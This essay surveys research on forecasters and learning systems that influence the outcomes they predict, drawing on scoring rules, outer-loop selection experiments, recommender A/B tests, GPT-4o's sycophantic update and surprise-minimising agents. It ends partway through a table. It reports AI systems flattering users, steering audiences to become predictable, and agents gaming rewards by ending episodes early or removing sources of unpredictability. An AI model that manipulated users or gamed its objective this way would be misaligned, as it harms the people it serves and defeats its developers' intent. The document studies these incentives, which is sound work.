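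For two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by penalising misreports much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With influence as strong as in the petrol example and an error limit of 0.01, their formula penalises a small misreport near a probability of 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as one near 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. For three outcomes, they proved that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every relation of a given strength.

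The discussion so far concerns a forecaster that maximises its score while accounting for its own influence on the outcome. Ordinary training doesn't directly produce such a forecaster. For any strictly proper scoring rule, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the honest ones, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and gradient descent reach them under suitable conditions. Removing the incentive to influence the outcome therefore improves honesty more than any change to the scoring rule.

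### Self-fulfilling forecasts that nobody rewarded

An honest forecast can still do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers who withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. The probability of a run is

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each accurate once readers have reacted to them. Suppose the newspaper retrains its AI after each forecast, so that the next forecast equals the last value of q. Its forecasts fall to 10% if it starts at 55%, but rise to 90% if it starts at 65%, in which case the bank will probably fail. Each retraining only corrects the forecast towards what happened, so the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to fail. A forecaster that deliberately chose the accurate forecast with the lowest expected squared error wouldn't protect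 the bank either, since that error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%.

Ordinary retraining has no general tendency to move towards predictable outcomes, although it can look like steering from outside in the bank example, where the forecasts make an uncertain situation fairly predictable and the loss falls. Retraining keeps the petrol forecast at 0.6, even though a higher forecast would make shortages easier to predict. In the bank example, it moves the forecast away from 60% because small errors there grow from one round to the next, whereas errors near 10% and 90% shrink.

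Byrnes describes a system that learns by predicting share prices. It doesn't publish its predictions, but people secretly read them and act on them. As a result, prices rarely fall when it predicts a rise, and often rise even when it predicts a fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prices rise 95% of the time after it predicts a rise and 70% of the time after it predicts a fall. Its predictions of a fall are then usually wrong, so training corrects them until it predicts only rises, and those predictions are usually right.

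The system guesses each price only after the price is settled, so Byrnes would call its training postdiction. Postdiction doesn't help here, because the system's earlier guesses have already affected the price. Byrnes couldn't think of a catastrophe this influence would cause without a far-fetched story, but he thought it was probably dangerous and certainly unwanted. His remedy is to let the system see what people do with its guesses. It can then learn that prices rise after people act on them, instead of attributing the rise to the companies. Byrnes admits that the system could still get this wrong early in training.

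Good accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of drift. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape their data yet make predictions that a limited set of computational tests can't distinguish from the true outcomes. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study whether accuracy among an app's current users carries over to everyone who might use it. In the worst case, current users fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them, so the accuracy developers measure is misleading.

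Abram Demski explored the same problem in a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional prediction machine that might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In the later discussion, one participant questioned whether a machine that wasn't searching for such prophecies would produce them. Demski replied that it could, and that the line between searching for a fixed point and drifting into one is blurry. He described a user who asks the machine what they will do and often does it if they can see how. The first predictions make the user's behavior slightly more regular. The machine then learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the user's behavior becomes more regular still.

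Demski thinks the machine and the user together perform an optimisation that neither performs alone. If the machine also learns to anticipate this process, it may immediately output something close to the end point. More of the search for a fixed point then happens inside the machine, although he says this haphazard process offers much weaker guarantees than a real search would.

The mathematics supports Demski's claim about the drift, but it gives no reason to expect the drift to end at the fixed point that is easiest to predict. Treutlein and Hudson argue that under ordinary training, which fixed point a system reaches depends on where it starts and on the details of the procedure. They consider this safer than having the system choose a fixed point for some purpose of its own, but warn that a fixed point reached by accident can still be bad. The bank at 90% is an example of a bad fixed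 point.

### Language models on a web they have influenced

Developers train each new language model partly on web pages, including some written by earlier models or by people those models influenced. One argument draws on *active inference*, a neuroscience theory that the brain reduces its prediction errors both by revising its expectations and by acting to make the world fit them. A language model trained once on old text only revises its expectations. According to the argument, its outputs are also actions, and later models learn from the results. Training could then favour computations that lower the loss by changing the world, and the models' beliefs would increasingly shape the world to match them.

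A supporting example is a good explanation of a mathematical formula that a model gives in conversations. People learn the explanation, and it spreads into papers and blogs. If the next model has or learns the computation that produces it, training will strengthen that computation because the explanation is now common in the data, even if the model doesn't want anything.

This argument is right about the feedback, but it overstates what training selects for. Training rewards the next model for predicting the explanation, not for the earlier model's success in spreading it. An explanation becomes common because people copy it, whether or not it makes text easier to predict, just as they would copy a bizarre joke that nobody could have predicted.

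Repeated copying can still make text more predictable as a side effect. Suppose a model uses two explanations equally often, people are three times as likely to republish one as the other, and each later model trains only on the republished text. The favoured explanation's share rises from 50% to 75%, then to 90%. The lowest achievable loss on the choice between them drops from 1 bit to 0.81 and then 0.47. No training update rewarded this drop, and the favoured explanation might be the longer and less predictable of the two.

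Fresh human writing works against such drift. Hardt models each new training set as a mixture:

new model = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × old model

Each part of the formula stands for a set of next-word probabilities, except λ, which is the share of text that the old model wrote. Every round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by λ. Even if the old model writes 90% of the data each round, the gap shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If it writes all of the data, the new model is the same as the old one, so it doesn't move towards easier text.

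Convergence is much slower if developers keep all the old data, as they often do. If each round's new data is 10% human text and 90% generated text, the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. At that rate, cutting the gap to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds, so in practice it would hardly close, although it never widens in this model.

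Hardt's calculation also leaves out two effects that matter for the active-inference argument. First, it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, but other researchers have found that repeated training on generated text can remove some of the original variety, which would make the text easier to predict. Second, it assumes that human writing stays the same, but people who learn phrases and explanations from language models will write differently, so the "human text" in the formula will depend on the models.

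The petrol formula can illustrate what that dependence might do. If people would use a certain phrase 30% of the time without the model's influence, and the model adds half its own rate of use to theirs, retraining settles at 60%. This doubles the use of the phrase, which is a large effect on the language, but retraining doesn't raise it further, even though any higher rate would be easier to predict.

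Continual training on live data would make the loop faster, and people have a commercial reason to do it because it would keep models up to date with the news. A faster loop would spread a model's habits more quickly and leave less time to notice a drift. Even then, the gradient would include the influence term only if the training method credited a model's outputs with their effect on its later loss.

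## Can selection among whole training runs bring the incentive back?

A training method can reward a model for influencing its data without changing the gradient. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. If one version happens to make its later data easier to predict, developers may keep it for its good score, even though no gradient step rewarded the influence. A process that compares whole training runs or models and keeps the best scorers is an *outer loop*, and the ordinary training inside each run is the *inner loop*.

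Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues raised this problem in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. For a fuller 2020 paper, Krueger and colleagues built small simulations to test whether an outer loop reveals an incentive that the inner loop hides.

### How population-based training works

Their main outer loop was population-based training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed it to tune hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent leaves alone, such as the size of its steps. It works like this:

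1. Start several learners with different hyperparameters.
2. Train each one by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
3. Score every learner.
4. Replace the weakest learners with copies of the strongest, including their weights.
5. Change the hyperparameters slightly at random, then go back to step 2.

In Krueger and colleagues' version, copies of the top fifth replace the bottom fifth. The score in step 3 can differ from the loss that gradient descent lowers. Jaderberg and colleagues consider this a main advantage, because developers often care about something they can measure but can't differentiate. They trained a translation model on the usual loss and selected on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

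Many outer loops choose only hyperparameters, which affect a model's behavior indirectly. Population-based training also copies weights between models many times in a single run, so it can spread a learned behavior directly.

### A prediction that makes the next one easier

The supervised test has no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with mean 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but if the learner's last prediction for y₂ was above 0.5, y₁ is 0. The loss is the squared error, summed here over both numbers.

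The best guess for each number is always 0. Guessing 0.5 for y₂ adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the average loss, but it removes the randomness from the next y₁:

| Habit | Loss on y₁ | Loss on y₂ | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0 for both | σ² | 1 | σ² + 1 |
| Keep the y₂ prediction just above 0.5 | 0 | about 1.25 | about 1.25 |

Steering therefore pays whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, it cuts the loss from 2 to about 1.25.

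Gradient descent still works against it, because each update on average moves the prediction for y₂ towards 0, no matter how easy the next y₁ will be to predict. With a step size of 0.01, each update shrinks the prediction by 2% on average, so a prediction of 0.6 drops below 0.5 in about ten steps.

The outer loop can select on the noise in this process. Each y₂ is random, so the learners' predictions scatter around 0, more widely when the step size is larger. The update rule implies that a learner's prediction is almost never above 0.5 with a step size of 0.01, but is above it about 7% of the time with a step size of 0.1. A learner whose prediction is above 0.5 gets an easy y₁ and tends to have a lower loss, so population-based training is more likely to copy its weights. The copies then start with predictions above 0.5 too. Gradient descent pulls those predictions back down, but the outer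 loop can keep replacing the copies.

The learners almost never steered without an outer loop, but they often did under population-based training with a large population. Steering became more common at shorter intervals, because the outer loop had more chances to act, and in larger populations, because they were more likely to contain a learner that steered by accident. Krueger and colleagues show most of these results as curves and state few failure rates, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

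### Cooperating with one's future self

In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs it half a point now and earns it a full point on the next step:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the better reward on the current step, but a learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners with a policy gradient method that gave future rewards no weight, so the learners were supposed to defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test because it behaves as if its effect on the next step counted.

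Learners without an outer loop defected, as intended. Learners under population-based training often cooperated if the population was large enough and the interval was short enough. The populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners.

Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. This is surprising because the outer loop then compares only current rewards, and defecting gives a higher current reward. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it now receives the point for that earlier cooperation.

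In one example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step the new defector earns 1/2, but the original one earns −1/2 because it also defected on the previous step. One step later both earn −1/2, less than the cooperators. If the copying continues, cooperators replace both defectors within a few steps.

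An outer loop can also reward cooperation by adding up rewards over time. To separate this effect from that of the correlation between successive moves, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a policy gradient method that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

They also found cooperation without any outer loop, using Q-learning with no weight on future rewards. Their learner scored each move by the average reward that had followed it. Because it mostly repeated its last move, most of the rewards it recorded for cooperating came right after an earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time, and this persisted when they extended runs to 50,000 steps. But it always learned to defect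 unless they started it with an invented memory of defecting twice and a first step that followed cooperation. The result shows that giving future rewards no weight doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore them, though it is little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

One of the paper's authors later proposed testing pretrained language models on the prisoner's dilemma. The results would be harder to interpret, because a language model might cooperate only because it imitates the many people in its training data who think ahead.

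### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender trains by ordinary supervised learning to predict the click. Showing a user an article always increases interest in similar articles among users of that type. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

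These rules guarantee that the audience will change, so the experiment measured whether an outer loop would make it change more. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the audience. In half the trials, they replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps.

The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

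A more accurate recommender might change its audience more just because it shows people what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop had changed their audiences more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that selection favoured changes to the audience in the stronger recommenders, but the researchers call their simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, and held when the mix of users was fairly even at the start and changed faster than the users' interests did.

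### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. In the supervised test, a learner that predicts above 0.5 for y₂ then makes y₁ easier to predict for the next learner to arrive. The outer loop ranks learners against one another, so helping a competitor makes a learner less likely to be copied. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to an environment it has influenced until after the next selection.

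This reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests and stopped every Q-learner from settling into cooperation. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with ten learners and an interval of one step, where the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work for the news recommender. The copies began with identical audiences, but these soon diverged, so swapping kept moving recommenders away from the audiences they had adapted to. This mostly hindered their learning when there was no outer loop, and hardly affected how much the audiences changed when there was one. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for this environment. It would also be difficult to use on a real news site, because it assumes that the copies don't influence one another, and real readers talk to each other.

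### Which real comparisons reward influence

Many forms of selection leave the fixed-data argument intact. Suppose developers train ten language models and keep the one with the lowest loss on a stored set of texts. All ten are tested on the same texts, so none gains by steering toward more predictable data. The exception is a model that corrupts its recorded score, which selection would reward, as any trial-and-error process would. The same reasoning applies when developers choose between checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, by their loss on stored text.

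The incentive can return when developers choose between models by how people respond to them. Companies do this with A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. If a version changes its users during the test, the change can affect its score.

Whether this rewards making people predictable depends on the score. Imagine a site where a recommender can predict half the users with 90% accuracy and the other half with 60%. If it keeps them all, it is 75% accurate. A second recommender that drives away half of the hard-to-predict users is 80% accurate, even though its predictions are no better for any user. The second recommender would win a comparison based on accuracy but lose one based on how many users stayed, because it lost a quarter of them. Companies usually care about keeping users, so their tests discourage this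 kind of steering. They may still reward other kinds of influence, such as making people dependent on the product.

### An automated outer loop at YouTube

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes an outer loop that Google has deployed at YouTube. Language-model agents propose changes to the recommender's code, train the altered versions and score them on logged user data. Another agent chooses the most promising versions for live A/B tests, which measure progress toward the company's long-term goals. People supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end. The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers work by hand.

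The measured gains were small. On the main page they tested, Wang and colleagues found that a change to the recommender's structure raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06%, and a new reward formula raised it by 0.05%. They don't report whether any of the changes made users more predictable or altered what users wanted. The recommender also already learns by reinforcement learning to raise a long-term reward, so its own training can reward influence on users. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several systems besides Google's in which language models propose and test improvements to recommenders.

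The choice of reward at YouTube closely resembles the file of zeros. The agents can rewrite the reward, which changes what the recommender learns to predict. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict only clicks will have a lower loss than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because clicks alone are easier to predict. If the agents chose rewards by loss, they would tend to choose whatever was easiest to predict, without manipulating any users. The system therefore evaluates new rewards by other measures, such as how well the model's predictions match the videos that people watch for a long time.

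### How ChatGPT updates are chosen

Chatbot developers also select models by how users respond. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a candidate model on a small number of ChatGPT users before release, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o did well in these tests, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update but began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

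The release test let this behaviour through but probably didn't create it. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the training rewards and thought this had probably contributed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that GPT-4o had learned largely from comparisons in which users picked the better of two responses. Such training rewards a model for pleasing people, whether or not doing so makes them easier to predict.

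Selection at release is also weak compared with the simulations. A decision to accept or reject an update provides at most one bit of information about which behaviour to keep, and OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. It may have tested many more candidates, but this is still far weaker selection than copying the best of 1,000 learners every few steps.

Longer tests would catch some of these failures, but they could also reward more influence. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time. A test that runs for months would show whether people tire of flattery, but it would also give a model credit for any habits it had formed in its users by then. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT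 for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. People may return because the model is useful or because they have become attached to it, and the return rate alone doesn't show which.

User retention had apparently already influenced a release. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a *New York Times* report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the flattering model, but managers overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

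Users can also influence which models stay in service. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o's admirers had once saved it from retirement and protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Some of them may have become attached to its warmth by using it, in which case the model helped create the preference that kept it running. Others may have already liked that style. OpenAI's decision to retire it anyway shows that developers can overrule this kind of selection.

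### Measured changes in users

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides the best field evidence that a recommender can prolong a change in behaviour. In a large randomised experiment, a platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign intended to promote social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from the change and adjusted their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Shifts in the kinds of content users saw helped the researchers distinguish this from the campaign's direct persuasive effect.

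The experiment measured real people, unlike Krueger and colleagues' simulation. But the platform started the change, and no outer loop selected the recommender for prolonging it. The result therefore supports the claim that a recommender can affect its own later data, but it doesn't show that selection increases this effect. Evidence about opinions is weaker. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically and in simulations that users who notice a recommender's influence can limit the shift in their opinions by consuming less of what it offers, but it doesn't test this on real users.

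Whether an A/B test rewards such effects depends partly on which recommenders train on the resulting data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a test that compares an older recommender with one that promotes recently published content. Users of the newer recommender produce more data about new content, and if both recommenders train on the pooled data, the older one benefits as well. The test then understates or distorts the difference between them, an error called symbiosis bias. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of this bias in a field experiment on a recommender with millions of users.

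Companies often make A/B tests more accurate by training each recommender only on data from its own users. The test then better reflects how each recommender would perform if it served everyone and its influence on users affected its later results. Separating the data this way is the opposite of context swapping, which passes the benefits of a recommender's influence to a competitor. Pooling the data passes on only some of those benefits, because users whom a recommender has changed still count towards its own score. Separating the data removes this partial protection, so it may also strengthen the incentive to steer users.

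## What happens when a system that acts is rewarded for low surprise?

Unlike companies that run A/B tests, some researchers have rewarded steering on purpose. They built agents that choose actions and get more reward when what happens next is easy to predict. The all-zeros worry is correct for these agents, even without an outer loop or an accident.

The *surprise* of an observation s is −log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability that a model gave it. A language model's loss has the same formula, and self-supervised training uses it to adjust the model's predictions about fixed data. Here, developers instead use its negative, log₂ p(s), as the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes actions more common if high rewards follow them. These actions help determine s.

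Suppose an agent can stand in a street, where its sensor shows one of eight equally likely readings each second, or in a dark room, where the reading never changes. Even a perfect model of the street leaves 3 bits of surprise per second, while a model that has learned the room's constant reading leaves almost none. Over 1,000 seconds, staying in the room reduces total surprise by nearly 3,000 bits, more than any improvement in the agent's model of the street could. The agent can cut itself off from the world just by entering the room, whereas Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent needed a delusion box to do so.

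### Why would it ever leave?

The longest-running argument about such agents concerns animals. According to the *free-energy principle*, the theory behind active inference, which is associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things persist by keeping their surprise low. An animal can't calculate its surprise directly, so the theory uses a stand-in called free energy:

free energy = surprise + D(the agent's guess about hidden causes ‖ the ideal guess)

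The divergence D is never negative, so free energy is never below surprise, and lowering free energy also limits surprise. Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark corner and stay there, a question known as the *dark-room problem*.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presents a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise only by how often each sensation has occurred, it should shut out its senses or go straight to the dullest place available, such as a dark room. If it can measure surprise against any interpretation of the world, the dark room stops being a problem, but the theory then seems true by definition.

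Friston answers that surprise always depends on the agent's model. When average loss is split into H(data) and D(data ‖ model), a dark room reduces the entropy H to zero, but D can be large if the agent's model assigns darkness a low probability. An animal built for a rich environment will find the room surprising and leave, but the dark is unsurprising to animals that evolved to live in caves.

In an invented example, the street agent's model is based on the equivalent of 97 past readings, 12 of each kind found in the street and one of darkness. Darkness then has a surprise of 6.6 bits, against about 3 for anything in the street, so an agent that looks one second ahead will leave the room. But if the model keeps learning, darkness becomes its most likely reading after 12 seconds there. An agent that stayed for 1,000 seconds would accumulate about 465 bits of surprise, compared with about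 3,000 in the street. A planner that knew its model would adapt should therefore stay, despite the higher surprise of the first few seconds. Friston's answer works only if the agent's expectations don't change with experience or the agent doesn't look far ahead.

In Friston's account, evolution supplies the expectations that resist revision. Thornton still objects that surprise reduction is compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise and all see the same pink blob. One treats it as a solid object and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of its edge. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston and Clark reply that evolution or a designer would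 weed out the robots with unsuitable expectations. For artificial agents, this means that much of the behaviour the theory attributes to surprise reduction comes from the designer's choice of model.

### Predictions that act as desires

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection in a stronger form. They argue that hunger need not drive the agent out, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there and correctly predicting his own hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". They also don't think the objection is answered by saying that exploring outside improves later predictions, because people also dance, ride rollercoasters and give to charity.

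They concede that an agent which predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms" has a reason to leave, since staying would prove it wrong, but they object that such predictions can explain any behaviour. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as either false or empty. It is also unclear why a thirsty agent would drink. Finding water would remove the mismatch between its prediction "I am drinking" and its dry throat, but dropping the prediction would often be easier. Making the prediction unrevisable doesn't help much, because people on a fast or a hunger strike do revise such predictions.

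In *Controlled Optimism*, one of two replies, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that agents hold optimistic predictions, such as normal blood sugar even during a famine, each with a degree of confidence called *precision*. An agent acts to fulfil a prediction that has high precision and lets the evidence change one that has low precision. On their account, a hunger striker's political expectation has temporarily gained more precision than the bodily one. They maintain that this is testable because, once a researcher specifies the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, the rest of its behaviour must follow from reducing long-term prediction error.

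In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the room, so that every bodily expectation comes true. They think people would still leave. They point out that a prediction counts as optimistic only relative to what someone wants, which brings back the desires the theory was meant to replace. Many predictions are also pessimistic. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to keep watch, although a pure error minimiser ought to drink more to make the prediction come true. Klein sided with them and added that a theory of the brain has to describe how the brain works as well as match behaviour.

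A designer can smuggle desires into a machine by writing them as expectations. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 points, and the agent is built to expect each in proportion to 2 raised to its points. The weights are 1, 2 and 8, so the probabilities are 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, and the surprises are 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits. Each extra point lowers the surprise by one bit, so an agent that minimises surprise against this fixed distribution behaves exactly like one that maximises points. Anyone who can choose the expectations freely can encode any finite list of rewards this way. Without such built-in expectations, the agent has strong reason to prefer the dark room, and it prefers something else only because the designer has given it a goal.

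### Does information gain solve the problem?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, gave the other reply. An agent that wants low surprise over a long period should first learn about the world, even if this increases its surprise for a while. They formalise this with *expected free energy*, which an agent calculates for each possible plan:

expected free energy = expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences − expected information gain

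Information gain is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it. Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes and a label shows which. Reading the label gives the agent 1 bit of information and sitting in the dark gives it none, so the agent will read the label unless its preferences favor the dark by more than 1 bit.

Seth and colleagues maintain that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), written earlier the same year by Seth's three coauthors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, undercuts part of that claim. They set out what they consider the more natural way to extend free energy into the future and found that it discourages exploration. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain, so the incentive to explore comes from subtracting that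 term. They then proposed an objective that does reward exploration, but they derived it from the difference between predicted and desired futures, not from low future surprise alone.

Other work also weakens the link. According to *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising information gain only if the agent's inferences are exact and its plan fully determines what it will observe. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) argues that standard methods can infer an agent's future sensations without expected free energy.

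Even where the information term belongs, it falls to zero as the agent learns. The label gives 1 bit of information on the first reading and none on the second. Once an agent has learned what it can about its surroundings, only its preferences can keep it out of the dark room. Sun and Firestone make a similar point about people who replay a favourite song, or who take a last exciting trip when terminally ill and have little future left to predict. They also object that nobody has specified how long the "long term" is. A developer has to set that length for an artificial agent, and the choice can determine what the agent does. If reaching the label adds 5 bits of surprise and reading it then removes 1 bit a day, an agent that plans four days ahead will not seek it out.

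### SMiRL: agents trained to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested what such agents do in practice. Their method, whose name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, has no built-in expectations in its basic form. At the start of each episode, such as one run of a video game, the agent has an almost blank record of what is normal. It then repeats a short cycle:

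1. The agent acts and observes the new state of the game.
2. The program rewards it with the logarithm of the probability that the current model gave that state.
3. The program refits the model to everything seen in the episode, including the new state.

The agent also observes the model's current parameters and the time, so it can learn how its actions now affect what will count as surprising later. This makes it the patient learner that Friston's reply doesn't cover. It earns reward by reaching states that are already familiar, and by making some set of states familiar and then staying in them.

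In Tetris, the model records only how often each square on a board 4 squares wide and 10 high has been full. If a square has been full in 10% of past states, finding it empty adds 0.15 bits of surprise and finding it full adds 3.3. Total surprise is lowest when the board looks much the same all the time. New pieces keep falling, so the agent can keep the board that way only by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost a game, matching an agent that Berseth and colleagues had rewarded for survival.

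The results were similar in other environments. In two levels based on the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge, and another learned to keep its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it. None of these agents received a reward for the task itself.

These environments were all *unstable*: they become disorderly unless something intervenes. Berseth and colleagues checked this by estimating the entropy of the states visited by three kinds of agent: one acting at random, one trained to seek novelty with a method called RND, and a SMiRL agent. The last three games in the table come from a set of Atari games on which novelty seeking usually works well. The estimates can be negative because some of the measurements are continuous, and they can only be meaningfully compared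 within a row.

| Game | Random | Novelty-seeking | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom, taking cover | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom, defending a line | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Carnival | 130.8 | 151.2 | 107.7 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Tetris and Doom, an agent that seeks novelty produces hardly more variety than one that acts at random, because the games create plenty of disorder by themselves and it takes skill to keep order. In Carnival and Gravitar, an agent needs skill to produce variety, so a surprise minimiser may be able to keep surprise low by doing very little. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent failed to reduce its entropy at all. Each of these results is an average of only three training runs.

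The appendix shows how easily agents learn a shortcut instead of the useful behaviour. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as they could, because a new one put them back in a familiar starting position. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training to prevent this. In Tetris, the equivalent of a dark room was to stack the pieces quickly in a single tower, which ended the game before the board could become varied. The researchers responded by clearing the board after a loss but letting the episode and its record continue, so that agents could no longer avoid surprise by losing. The agents became good at Tetris after this change.

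Some of the agents also reduced surprise by removing its source. In Carnival, a shooting gallery game, the agent reduced the number of moving objects on the screen. That is harmless in a game, but people are a large source of unpredictability in the real world, and the reward does not distinguish them from any other source.

In one maze, enemies chase the agent until it reaches a safe room, and the doors on the way change position in every episode. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode to have much less later. This supports Seth and colleagues' claim that short-term surprise can reduce surprise in the long run, though the agent's exploration still led to a more predictable room.

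Berseth and colleagues also made practical use of the fact that surprise, in Friston's sense, depends on the agent's model. They filled the Tetris agent's record in advance with a checkerboard pattern, and it arranged its pieces to imitate the pattern. Its expectations determined its goal, as in the example with 0, 1 and 3 points. A more common use is to add a small surprise penalty to an ordinary reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this in a simulation of energy pricing. With a weight of about 0.12 on the SMiRL reward, energy use became steadier than without it. The agent then prefers stability, but the main reward limits how far it will go to get it.

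### Rewards for error and rewards for progress

Many researchers have done the opposite, giving agents a curiosity reward when their models predict badly. This encourages the agents to visit places they can't yet predict well. In Berseth and colleagues' experiments, the curiosity reward worked poorly in unstable environments. It led Tetris agents to build ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows, and it led humanoids to jump off the cliff.

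An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck, much as an agent rewarded for low surprise can get stuck in a dark room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) describes a *curiosity trap*, in which an agent keeps choosing actions with random outcomes because they always look uncertain. The usual example is a screen of static. If each frame is one of eight equally likely patterns, the agent's loss stays at 3 bits however long it watches, so the reward never shrinks. The paper's formula for expected free energy includes a term that favours uncertain outcomes, which the agent's preferences have to counterbalance.

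A reward for *learning progress* pays for the reduction in error instead. Imagine an agent with three ways to spend its time:

| | Loss at first | Loss after practice | Which reward favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar dark room | 0 bits | 0 bits | Low surprise |
| A screen of static | 3 bits | 3 bits | Prediction error, indefinitely |
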